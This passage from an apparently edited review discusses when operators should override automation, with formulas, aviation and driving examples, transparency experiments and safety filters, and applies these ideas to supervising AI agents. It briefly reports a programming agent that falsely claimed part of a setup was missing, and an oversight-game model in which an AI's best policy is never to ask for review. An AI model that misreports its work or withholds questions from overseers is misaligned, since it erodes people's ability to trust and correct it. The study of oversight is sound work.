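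A process plant usually allows more time. In the reactor example, the operator has ten minutes between the alarm and the automatic shutdown. Suppose the operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, four to find that a cooling pump has failed and one to start the spare pump. The cooling then takes three minutes to stop the temperature rise. The total is nine minutes, so the operator avoids the shutdown with a minute to spare. If the temperature rises twice as fast, the operator has only five minutes and the shutdown comes first.

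*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential paper about industrial control rooms, similarly bases the choice between manual and automatic shutdown on how quickly a failure develops. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says the plant should not be built. For failures between these extremes, operators may be able to gain time with responses practised until they are automatic, which requires frequent training on a realistic simulator.

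### When permission to override pays

Having time to override does not mean that the operator will use it well. Let $q$ be the chance that an intervention is right. Let $r_w$ be the chance that the operator overrides a wrong intervention, and $C_w$ the cost that this avoids. Let $r_r$ be the chance that the operator overrides a right intervention, and $C_r$ the cost of the harm that follows. Permitting the override reduces the expected loss when

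$$(1-q)\,r_w\,C_w>q\,r_r\,C_r$$

Suppose operators override 60 percent of wrong interventions and 10 percent of right ones. A wrong intervention that goes ahead causes a loss of 1 unit, and overriding a right one causes a loss of 10.

| | $q=0.9$ | $q=0.09$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from overriding wrong interventions | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Expected loss from overriding right interventions | 0.90 | 0.09 |
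| Better policy | Forbid the override | Permit it |

The better policy differs between the columns because right interventions are ten times as common in the first. With these values, the two policies are equally good at $q=0.375$. The table's two values of $q$ also roughly match how often the earlier alarm was right, which was 9 percent of the time alone and 91 percent when a second sensor confirmed it. An engineer who adds such a sensor may therefore also need to reconsider the override.

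The result reverses again if overriding a correct intervention causes a loss of 100 units. The expected loss at $q=0.09$ then rises to 0.9, and forbidding the override is better even though the system is usually wrong. A chemical plant is close to this case, because a needless shutdown loses some production and a missed one may cause an explosion. In an aircraft, a wrong intervention can be as deadly as the danger it was meant to prevent. If both losses are 10 units, allowing the override is better up to $q=0.86$.

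Whether to allow overrides also depends heavily on how well operators can tell right interventions from wrong ones. If they never overrode a right one, allowing overrides would help whenever they overrode any wrong ones. But a hurried or startled operator may judge little better than chance. The formula also leaves out what people do when they cannot override a system they dislike, such as switching it off in advance.

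### What it costs to ask

An approval prompt takes up the operator's time even when the action is safe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cost per action of running an AI agent, written here with slightly different symbols:

$$K(a)=c\,(1-a)+h\,a\,(1+\beta a)$$

The variable $a$ is the share of actions that the agent takes without human review, and $c$ is the cost of reviewing one action. The expected harm from one unreviewed action starts at $h$ and grows with $a$ at a rate set by $\beta$, because errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If $\beta$ is zero, the best policy is to review every action when $h > c$ and none when $h < c$. Otherwise, the total cost is lowest at $a=(c-h)/(2\beta h)$, as long as this lies between 0 and 1.

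In the worked examples, a person should review about a fifth of an agent's actions when the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and 92 percent of them when it is 80 percent of the review cost. The model is conceptual, and its values have not been estimated from data. The formula also assigns no harm to reviewed actions, as if reviewers caught every error. Each extra prompt would bring less benefit if reviewers were tired.

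Asking a person can also cause delay. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person who is often busy. The best policy is to search a certain number of times before asking. After asking, the agent should keep searching while the person is unavailable, as long as the waiting and answering time this is likely to save outweighs the effort of another search. In one example, the agent stops after five failed searches. Searching can supply missing facts, such as the location of a file, but not missing permission, such as the owner's consent to delete it.

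Asking is also useful only if it can change what happens. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI and a person who each know something the other doesn't. In one version of the game, an action is harmful only when both pieces of information point to danger. The person decides whether to oversee the AI based on how common danger generally is, and she shuts it down whenever she oversees it. If she considers danger too rare to justify oversight, the AI's best policy is never to ask, even when its own information is alarming, because asking carries a penalty and she would not step in. This result assumes that she cannot use the AI's information in her decision. A prompt that explained the AI's concern could change her mind.

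### The case for human command

Billings was a NASA researcher who had worked with pilots and aircraft makers for 35 years. His first principle is that "the human operator must be in command". US regulations make the captain responsible for the flight's safety and give them nearly unlimited authority to fulfil that responsibility. Billings argues that a captain who is responsible for the outcome needs the power to affect it.

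This principle implies that pilots must be involved in the flight to command it, and informed about it to be involved. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it must behave predictably and always alert them when it fails. The automation should monitor the pilots too. Pilots need to know what the automation is set to do, and the automation needs data on what the pilots intend to do. Billings also warns that too much information can be at least as dangerous as too little.

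Billings argues on practical grounds that aircraft, weather and computers go wrong in ways that designers do not foresee. People can reason about a new problem by analogy, but in 1991 computers could do so only in narrow areas. He therefore recommends that designers let pilots exceed normal operating limits in an emergency unless there are "truly compelling reasons" not to. He prefers soft limits, which resist the pilot's command without blocking it.

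Billings supports this with one incident in which the pilots of a wide-body airliner banked abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several in which pilots pulled harder than the aircraft's legal load limit. Nearly all of the overloaded aircraft survived, though with damage. The first incident is evidence against tight bank limits, but not against the Airbus limit of 67 degrees. The overloads are better evidence, since a hard limit would have prevented them. However, such cases cannot show how often a hard limit would have saved an aircraft whose pilot pulled too hard.

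Billings qualifies his first principle by accepting that some tasks are so urgent that only automation can perform them. He also doubts that asking for consent is enough to keep pilots involved, because nobody at the time knew how to stop consent from becoming a formality. He objects most strongly to automation that acts on its own without regard to the wider situation. For example, some engine controllers of the time reduced an engine to idle when they detected excessive speed, even if the other engines had already stopped, and the crew could not disable this function.

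### The case for machine authority when time is short

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine should sometimes take control on its own initiative because people may be distracted, mistaken or too slow. They therefore reject the claim that the human must always have final authority. They point out that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If this means a human must always be in control, it prohibits automatic braking.

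The model's first case is a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows suddenly. A warning prevents the crash only if the monitor detects the danger, detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response. If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, for example, a warning prevents 66 percent of these crashes and automatic braking prevents 94 percent.

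This comparison covers only situations that really are dangerous. Automatic braking always does better in them because a warning needs the same conditions to work, plus one more. In safe situations, both designs make mistakes equally often, but needless braking is worse than a needless warning because another car may hit the braking car from behind.

Inagaki and Sheridan also point out that a system that brakes by itself can wait longer before acting than one that warns the driver, because it does not have to leave the driver time to respond. Waiting lets it collect more information and make fewer false alarms, so its interventions can be right more often. In the formula for expected loss, this raises $q$ and weakens the case for an override.

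In the second situation, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming from behind, so the machine has to stop something the driver wants to do. With hard protection, the car ignores the steering input for a while. Soft protection stiffens the wheel, but the driver can still turn it with more force. Hard protection prevents the most crashes when the danger is real, but if the monitor detects a danger that isn't there, it blocks a safe lane change that soft protection would only make harder.

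In simulator experiments that Inagaki and two other colleagues published in 2007 and 2008, drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented more crashes than warnings did and the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suspect that people welcome help with something they failed to do but resist a machine that stops them from doing what they want. They propose letting the driver take back authority, as soft protection does.

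This brings Inagaki and Sheridan close to Billings. All three accept that a machine may have to act before anyone can consent, and all three recommend limits that a determined operator can overcome. They disagree mainly about the default. Billings wants a strong reason before a machine limits the pilot, whereas Inagaki and Sheridan think authority should depend on the situation.

In the lane-change example, if the monitor wrongly predicts a lane change and stiffens the wheel, a driver who keeps going straight will feel nothing. A sound announcing the protection would turn this harmless mistake into a nuisance. A driver who does steer against the stiffened wheel can tell from the resistance that the system has intervened.

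### Moving authority back and forth

Adaptive sharing lets authority move between the operator and the machine as conditions change. For example, a car might only warn an attentive driver but brake for a distracted one. Billings similarly recommends that automation help pilots most when their workload is high and less when it is low, so that they have something useful to do on a quiet flight.

Designers then need a rule for switching. Bainbridge describes a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse in which a computer took over decisions when other tasks were waiting for the operator. It stepped in when one task was waiting if the operator was controlling the aircraft by hand, and when three were waiting if the autopilot was flying. But people don't always want help when, in theory, they should. In earlier work by Sinaiko, operators let the computer make most of the assignments when the workload was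 light and overrode it much more often when the workload was heavy.

The operator also has to know which tasks are theirs and which are the machine's, or the two will resemble a human team in which nobody is sure who is responsible. Every extra condition for switching control between them makes the machine harder to predict, which conflicts with Billings's requirement that pilots understand the automation well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

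Handing control from the machine to the human can also go wrong. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) examine cars that drive themselves until they ask the human to take over. They derive the best design for that request and conclude that the industry's scale of driving automation lacks at least one important level.

A supervisor who takes control back from an AI agent may still use the agent's suggestions, so mistakes remain possible. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a programming agent tried to open a file in the wrong place, although it had already found the right location. It later reported that part of the setup was missing, even though it had read the code that contained it. After the first error, a supervisor could take control, check the agent's later claims more carefully,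 or let it continue. The supervisor must also decide how much checking is worthwhile and when to let the agent work alone again.

### How automation removes the operator's practice

The calculations so far treat the operator's speed and judgement as fixed. Bainbridge argues that automation makes both worse. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when something goes wrong. But an operator who rarely controls the process loses the skill to do so. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with few actions, whereas inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which demands more skill than usual.

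Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from automation has no such preparation and must act on very little information. This lengthens the understanding step in the time formula, perhaps by far more than the system's designer allowed.

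Monitoring automation is difficult for operators. According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. The automation may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously.

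An operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if engineers installed it because it decides faster and better than a person. Bainbridge calls such checking "an impossible task". The operator can at most judge whether the overall result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge suggests giving operators a period of manual control in each shift, or regular simulator practice if that is impractical. Since a simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. Operators at plants with frequent alarms get practice during normal work, so the most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training. Bainbridge makes a strong case that skills fade, but gives no rate of decline from which a company could calculate how much practice its operators need.

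### The same argument about AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. They summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal, judge each proposed action and follow a long stream of plans, tool calls and results. After many approval prompts, users stop reading closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

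Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that an ordinary control room doesn't have. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate an AI system. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may produce more of them, which would make careless approval even easier. They present this as a potential failure and have not measured it.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent carries out actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to form good habits. Their evidence that the harm is already occurring is weaker. It includes developers' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays. Neither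 shows how much worse people become at supervising agents, or how quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and activity logs to solve the problem. Their proposals include showing related changes together and requiring explicit checks before important actions. But explanations can be wrong, and a tired person may not read them critically. Better software also cannot fix a job that rewards people for approving as much as possible. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff and give the reviewing to someone who doesn't benefit from approval.

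A more radical objection is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people intend, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this and that current rules still require oversight. They also doubt that training on user preferences will produce such AI, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less critical.

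One remedy Mitchell and colleagues suggest is planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. This raises the base rate of errors in the alarm calculation and gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. It also measures how often they miss an error. But it conflicts with Bainbridge's warning that artificially increasing a computer's failures would destroy the operator's trust in it. Telling reviewers that some errors are deliberate might reduce this problem, but they would still spend time on planted errors that posed no threat.

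### The values that need measuring

Formulas like these can show which facts matter, but the facts must come from elsewhere. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* presents a method for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. The method requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the prior probability of failure, the costs of wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones. Laboratory measurements may not apply to daily use, where dangers are much rarer and operators have other work.

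The time calculation also has to account for the slowest drivers. If the average response time is 1.8 seconds, a system that allows exactly that long will give many drivers too little time. Measured takeover times can help show how slow the slowest drivers are, and records of daily use can supply override rates. The chance that an intervention was right is harder to measure, because a successful intervention prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. If a car brakes automatically and stops in time, nobody can be sure that the driver would not have braked a moment later.

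Small uncertainties in these values may not matter, but large ones can reverse a decision. In the alarm example, 9 percent of alarms are true if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and 50 percent are true if it is 1 in 100. With the costs and override rates from the table, the designer should permit the override in the first case and forbid it in the second.

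## Experiments on what operators should be shown

Operators can use an override well only if they understand what the machine is doing. In the braking example, the inattentive driver needed 1.8 seconds to respond, including one second to understand what the machine was doing. A display of the machine's state, intentions and reasons might shorten that time, or it might give the driver more to read. Researchers have tested such transparency mainly by having people do the same task with a plain display and a fuller one, then comparing their decisions, workload and situation awareness.

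Experimenters often measure awareness by freezing a simulation and asking participants what is happening and what will happen next. But a good score doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

### Checking a machine's advice

Transparency has helped most clearly when people judge a machine's proposal before it is carried out. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on safety-critical work. In six of them, participants evaluated proposals, such as plans for defending a base with uncrewed vehicles. More transparency tended to improve their decisions, and none of the six found a change in workload. Results were also moderately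 positive for people who supervised automation and could step in, but unclear for people who only watched it. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, who may use a display differently from trained operators.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. A program recommended one of them and was right 80 percent of the time. A plain display showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A fuller display added charts of how the program had scored each vehicle, including the effect of conditions such as rain. If the program had not accounted for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so a careful participant could find the mistake.

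Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments with this task, including two new ones. On average, the fuller display made people faster, lowered their reported workload and helped them accept correct recommendations. But it didn't help them reject wrong ones, and it made them more inclined to agree with the program in general.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants accepted 94 percent of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88 percent with medium transparency. If a program is right in 80 of 100 missions, that difference amounts to about five more good decisions. The experiment found no overall gain from higher transparency when the program was wrong, which is when the person's judgement matters most.

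For overrides, this suggests that explanations mainly reduce $r_r$, the chance that an operator overrides a correct intervention. Halving $r_r$ would halve the expected loss from those overrides. But if $r_w$, the chance of overriding a wrong intervention, stays the same, explanations give little protection against the monitor's mistakes. The comparison is loose because these participants judged advice at a desk while nothing was moving.

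*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* found a similar pattern with an automated aid for judging whether others were hostile. Explanations raised trust in the aid from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. Participants followed the aid in 71 percent of the cases in which it was wrong, and explanations made no difference to this rate, so the added trust was of little use.

The evidence is mixed. Three of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found that transparency helped people reject wrong proposals, so the effect may depend on how easily a person can check the advice. But in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. We would expect an uncertain average if some displays help and others get in the way.

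Tatasciore and colleagues let participants in their two new experiments choose when to see more detail. Participants chose the fuller display on 41 percent of missions, and more often on those that seemed difficult. But their decisions were no more accurate than with either fixed display. They may have been poor at judging when they needed help, or unwilling to read more than they had to.

### Army aviators with four tasks at once

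Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested transparency on busier participants in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025). At a US Army laboratory, 24 aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours each completed four ten-minute sessions at a computer. They had to keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, turn off warning lights within five seconds, tune a radio when they heard their callsign, and keep two fuel tanks near a set level. A program estimated their workload from the tasks they were doing. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the program proposed or started automating one task. When it fell below a lower limit, the program proposed or started returning a task to the aviator.

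This automation was meant to reduce workload. It did not watch for danger or prevent accidents, and the aviators lost only points when they made mistakes. The experiment can therefore show how a display burdens a busy operator and what difference consent makes, but not how a pilot reacts when a machine takes the controls to avoid a crash.

With the opaque display, the aviators' only view of the automation was a set of switches, one for each task. The transparent display added a panel with the workload estimate for the past ten seconds, a forecast for the next five, and the limits at which the program would act. The aviators could also use the panel to adjust how the program made decisions.

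The experimenters tested each of these two displays with two kinds of handoff. In the voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In the forced sessions, the program moved tasks back and forth automatically, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse the change.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays raised workload and that voluntary handoffs improved trust calibration (how well trust matches what the automation can do). They rank the opaque display with voluntary handoffs as the best combination and the transparent display with forced handoffs as the worst. They recommend plain displays by default, with explanations during training or on request.

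The averages in their own report support only part of this:

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the session (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Score for radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
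| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Viewing time on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

Workload ratings hardly differed between the transparent and opaque displays. With the transparent display, aviators multitasked better, handled the warning lights slightly better and anticipated what came next much better, all by statistically significant margins. Only their understanding of the current situation was better with the opaque display.

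The contradiction may come from how the researchers combined about ten measures into composite scores. They reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, and may then have misread whether a high composite score was good or bad. In any case, the study is weak evidence that transparency burdens operators. The ranking of the four combinations is also doubtful, since the transparent display with voluntary handoffs looks at least as good on most of the separate measures.

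The benefit of voluntary handoffs is better supported. With either display, aviators who made the decision themselves understood the situation better and did better on the radio task. However, one of the awareness questions asked which tasks the program had automated, and people more easily remember a handoff they made themselves. These aviators were also somewhat worse at reporting details such as which warning lights were on.

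The finding about trust is based mainly on where the aviators looked. They spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had chosen to automate it, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust. No other single measure of trust, including the questionnaire, differed reliably. Watching less could also mean trusting too much, since the automation was designed to score only about 80 percent on that task. A better test of calibration would vary the automation's reliability and check whether the aviators watched it more closely when it performed worse.

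Vogl and colleagues accept that in an emergency a system must sometimes take control without the crew's consent, for example to avoid a collision. They want the system to clearly justify doing so and to offer the crew a quick way to take control back.

### A collision filter that failed without warning

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology that involved a runtime safety system. The experiment put 28 people, with an average age of 23, in a simulated aircraft cabin. An automated pilot flew the aircraft along a coast while the participant identified armed ships among fishing and cargo vessels. Flying too close to an armed ship damaged the aircraft, and the map marked each danger zone with a red circle.

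In the basic mode, the automated pilot followed a search pattern and the participant had to steer it around the danger zones by setting new waypoints. The other mode added a route planner and a minimal-change filter that kept the aircraft out of the zones. With few ships, damage was negligible in both modes. With many ships, the filter reduced damage and made the results more consistent across participants. Missions also took longer, by as much as 20 percent according to a later paper from the group.

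Under the high workload, 70.3 percent of participants passed a question testing their awareness of the situation after using the basic mode, compared with 44.4 percent after the mode with the filter, a difference of about seven people. This gap may reflect the questions as much as the filter, because the two modes had different questions. One question for the basic mode asked how many red targets (armed ships) had appeared and accepted an answer that was off by one. One for the filter mode asked which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Counting armed ships was close to the participants' job, but they had little reason to remember which quarter was emptiest.

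Eye tracking also gave no sign that participants stopped paying attention, since they looked at the control station just as much with the filter as without it. They could still have lost awareness, because people can look at a map without working out what it means.

The filter's failures are more informative than the awareness scores. Sometimes the danger zones overlapped, or ships closed in and left no safe path. The set of safe commands in the earlier formula, $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$, was then empty. The aircraft continued into the danger zone without a warning and took damage unless the participant noticed and rerouted it by hand.

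Agbeyibor and colleagues describe this as over-reliance on the automation. The display probably contributed too. Even a working filter, if it intervenes late, lets the aircraft head towards danger for a while, so an aircraft whose filter was about to turn it away would have looked much like one whose filter had failed on the map. By the time the participant could see that the aircraft had not turned when it should have, there was little time left to act.

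Participants complained in interviews about the lack of transparency. Some had noticed that the aircraft did not turn immediately towards a new waypoint. It needed room to turn, but the map showed its route as straight lines. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest drawing the real, curved path instead. This would give participants useful information without adding another panel.

The group also compared more ways of dividing decisions between the person and the machine. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants became frustrated when the AI changed their route without explaining why. Under high workload, awareness was highest in a mode where participants could request suggestions for a better search route and then accept or veto them. This agrees with the Army results on voluntary handoffs. Both experiments gave people time to consider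 a suggestion, which they may not have in an emergency.

### Directing the operator's attention

Designers can also try to direct the operator's attention without adding explanations. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested this in real aircraft during combat manoeuvres. A simulated autonomous pilot appeared to be in control, and participants had to check that it was flying safely while they worked on other combat tasks. The researchers measured where participants looked, and compared flights with and without a system for calibrating attention. With the system, task performance and trust increased and workload fell.

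This setting is more realistic than a desktop task, and the result suggests that help with monitoring need not add to a pilot's workload. But higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. For safety, the more important result would be how often pilots notice the autonomy starting a dangerous manoeuvre.

Telling people to be careful seems to help less than giving them a more transparent display. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a program assessed whether participants' trust in its recommendations was appropriate and, if it wasn't, showed a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not make their decisions more accurate, but a more transparent display did. A reminder to check may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

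A third approach adjusts the filter to the operator's attention. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) used eye-tracking glasses to adjust $\alpha$, the constant that limits how quickly a filter lets the machine approach danger. While the participant looked at the control station, $\alpha$ could rise to 100 times its starting value, which let the aircraft fly faster and closer to the danger zones. When the participant looked away, $\alpha$ fell again and the filter became more cautious. In tests with 21 people, the adjustable filter kept damage low without lengthening missions as the fixed filter had. Participants reported more workload than with the fixed filter, but less than with no filter.

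The method treats looking at the display as evidence of awareness, but the group's earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption. A participant who stares at the map while thinking about a radio call will get a more permissive filter. Operators may also find the aircraft harder to predict if its behaviour depends on where they are looking.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about transparency is about when people receive the information. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave participants an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships. Participants followed the aid more often and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it used. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence next to each recommendation did not help.

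The content of the message matters as well as its timing. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found that showing the program's reasoning during the task improved accuracy, but showing confidence information did not. A label such as "highly confident" indicates how likely an error is in general, but not where to look for one. A chart of the factors the program considered lets people compare them with the map.

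Time pressure and competing tasks limit what operators can do with this information. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, earlier experiments found that each reduces accuracy and that transparency does not make up for either loss. A plant operator with ten minutes to spare can study a chart, but the driver approaching the wall doesn't have time to read even a short sentence.

The layout of the display also matters. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear control room operators. The first two placed information about automatic actions next to the equipment concerned and added spoken or visual messages. Across these two experiments, operators reported lower workload and responded faster to problems. In the third, an automated agent ran a large part of the plant, and separate screens showed its activities. Operators became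 worse at noticing when the process was going wrong, perhaps because the new screens drew their attention away from the plant. The type of automation had also changed, so the screens may not be the only cause.

In another experiment in the same review, adding a reason to a robot's message increased participants' reported workload without improving their awareness. In the shorter version, the robot reported that it saw an obstacle and was turning. The longer version added that it was turning to avoid a collision, which participants could already guess. The extra workload apparently came from having more to read.

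The task determines whether people can use the information. Someone evaluating a proposal can immediately use an explanation to decide whether to accept the proposal, while someone who only monitors the machine has nothing to decide. This may be one reason why the results for monitoring are unclear. Explanations can still improve understanding during monitoring. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers automated ships, found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they increase trust.

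### Before the system acts

A runtime safety system has to communicate when it is about to act, when it is acting and why, and when it can no longer protect the operator. These three messages leave the operator different amounts of time and call for different responses, so a single "transparent" or "opaque" setting for all of them makes little sense.

A message that the system is about to act prepares the operator and gives an attentive one a chance to respond or cancel. It should show what the system will do and how soon, but not why. A simple visual cue can do this, such as the one before the F-16's automatic pull-up or the arrows on a racing simulator's screen.

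Touch can also alert operators, especially when they are looking elsewhere. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that people often responded faster to cues felt through their hands than through the seat, although this depended on the situation. A vibrating steering wheel therefore has an advantage over a vibrating seat if the driver is holding the wheel.

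If there is more time, the display can show the planned manoeuvre continuously. In their later experiment, Jimenez Cortes and colleagues drew the path the automated pilot would take around danger zones and added a panel for alerts. An operator can compare such a path with the situation before the aircraft turns. A missing path could mean that the filter has no plan, but the experiment did not test this because it used stationary ships and starting positions from which the filter could always find a solution.

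### While the system is acting

Once the intervention begins, the operator needs to know that the machine caused the change. Otherwise, a pilot may mistake a filter's correction for a fault in the controls. Unexplained changes like this caused the frustration in the Georgia Tech experiment. With a minimal-change filter, the display could show the requested command next to the one that reached the motors.

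The reason for an intervention is useful when the operator can't easily guess it. In the second nuclear experiment, operators reported better awareness when messages included both the equipment failure and its cause, but not when they included only the failure. An experienced operator may need the cause to decide whether to override the automation or repair something else first.

In a fast emergency, the system may have to wait until the operator regains control before explaining its action in full. A driver whose car has just braked by itself could then see that it braked for a cyclist on the right, and check whether the cyclist was there. That would be too late to override the braking, but it could help the driver judge the next intervention. The experiments described here did not compare explanations given during an emergency with those given afterward.

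### When the system can no longer protect the operator

Operators most urgently need to be told when protection has failed, because they may be the only safeguard left. In the Georgia Tech experiment, the software could in principle have raised an alarm as soon as it found no safe command. An earlier warning would have been even better, for example when the number of safe routes was shrinking.

Such a message should also make clear what still works. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe experiments in which an uncrewed aircraft sent its operator the message "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Participants who received information about the aircraft's remaining abilities reported better awareness and lower workload. The message gave them a specific job, whereas with a general fault light they would have had to work out what the aircraft could still do.

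The car approaching a wall shows why this information should come early. At 15 m/s, the switching system brakes 12.5 m from the wall, based on an assumed deceleration of 9 m/s². If the road is wet and the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², the car needs 22.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 36 km/h. A message when the road becomes slippery would let the driver slow down and leave more distance, whereas a message when the system brakes would be useless.

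A system cannot warn operators about a danger that its monitor has missed. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that an anti-collision system for ships could draw boxes around the objects it has detected, so that a navigator who sees a boat without a box would know that the system may not avoid it. The charts in the uncrewed-vehicle task offered the same kind of clue, since a factor the system had overlooked had no symbol, but on average they did not help people reject wrong advice.

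## Experiments on interventions and takeovers

Most participants in the display experiments judged a proposal or watched a machine work. In other experiments, people sat at a steering wheel while a machine changed their steering and braking, or had to take back control of a moving car at short notice. The results can replace some of the values assumed in the theory, such as the 1.8-second response time of an inattentive driver.

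### Two filters on a racing circuit

Oh and colleagues compared a last-moment switch with a smoother, minimal-change filter in a car-racing simulator. Their 83 volunteers used a real steering wheel and pedals to drive a sports car around a virtual copy of the Silverstone circuit, with a slower car to overtake. For ten minutes, 29 drove with the switch, 29 with the filter and 25 with no help. All of them knew they might receive AI assistance, but not whether they would.

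Both filters used the same monitor, a neural network that the researchers trained for more than three weeks. Differences between the two groups therefore come from how the filters intervened, not from how well they detected danger. The network estimates a safety value $Q(x,u)$ for a state $x$ and a command $u$. This value is roughly the smallest gap that will remain between the car and the track's edge or the other car if the driver gives the command $u$ now and the safest possible driving follows. $V(x)$ is the highest value of $Q(x,u)$ over all commands $u$. The safe set is the set of states where $V(x)$ is not negative.

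The switch leaves the driver alone until $V$ reaches zero, then substitutes the safest command:

$$u_{\text{act}}=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } V(x)>0\\[2pt] \arg\max_{u}\,Q(x,u) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The smooth filter applies the earlier minimal-change formula, but accepts only commands that don't use up the safety margin too quickly:

$$Q(x,u)\ge 0.7\,V(x)$$

A single command may therefore use at most 30 percent of the remaining margin, and the system makes about 30 such decisions a second. In the wall example, a car travelling at a steady 15 m/s loses 0.5 m of spare distance between decisions. The smooth filter would step in when about 1.7 m was left, only a ninth of a second earlier than the switch would. That is too little time for the driver to respond, but it lets the braking build up over several steps.

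The smooth filter tests 2,000 commands between the driver's command and the safest one, then uses whichever passing command is closest to the driver's. Searching among all possible commands was less safe because the network's estimates contain errors.

They chose the value 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. Later they tested ten settings with an automated driver and found that higher values made the ride smoother but changed the driver's commands more. The constant $\alpha$ in the wall example involves the same tradeoff.

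### Smaller corrections, more often

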